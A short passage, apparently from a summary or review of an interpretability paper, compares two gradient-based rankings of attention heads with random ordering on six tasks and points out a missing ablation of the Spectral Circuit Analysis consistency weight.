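They also tested two simpler rankings of single heads. One used only the average squared size of the head's gradient and did little better than a random order. The other used only the consistency of the gradient's direction, and did no better than random over most of the range on four of the six tasks. A head with tiny but perfectly consistent gradients gets the highest possible score under this ranking, which may explain its poor results.

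Both rankings use gradients of the head's weights instead of multiplying the gradient by the head output, so neither is the signed mean or the mean absolute score. The six baselines don't include a version of Spectral Circuit Analysis without its consistency weight, so the comparison doesn't show whether that weight improves the ranking.
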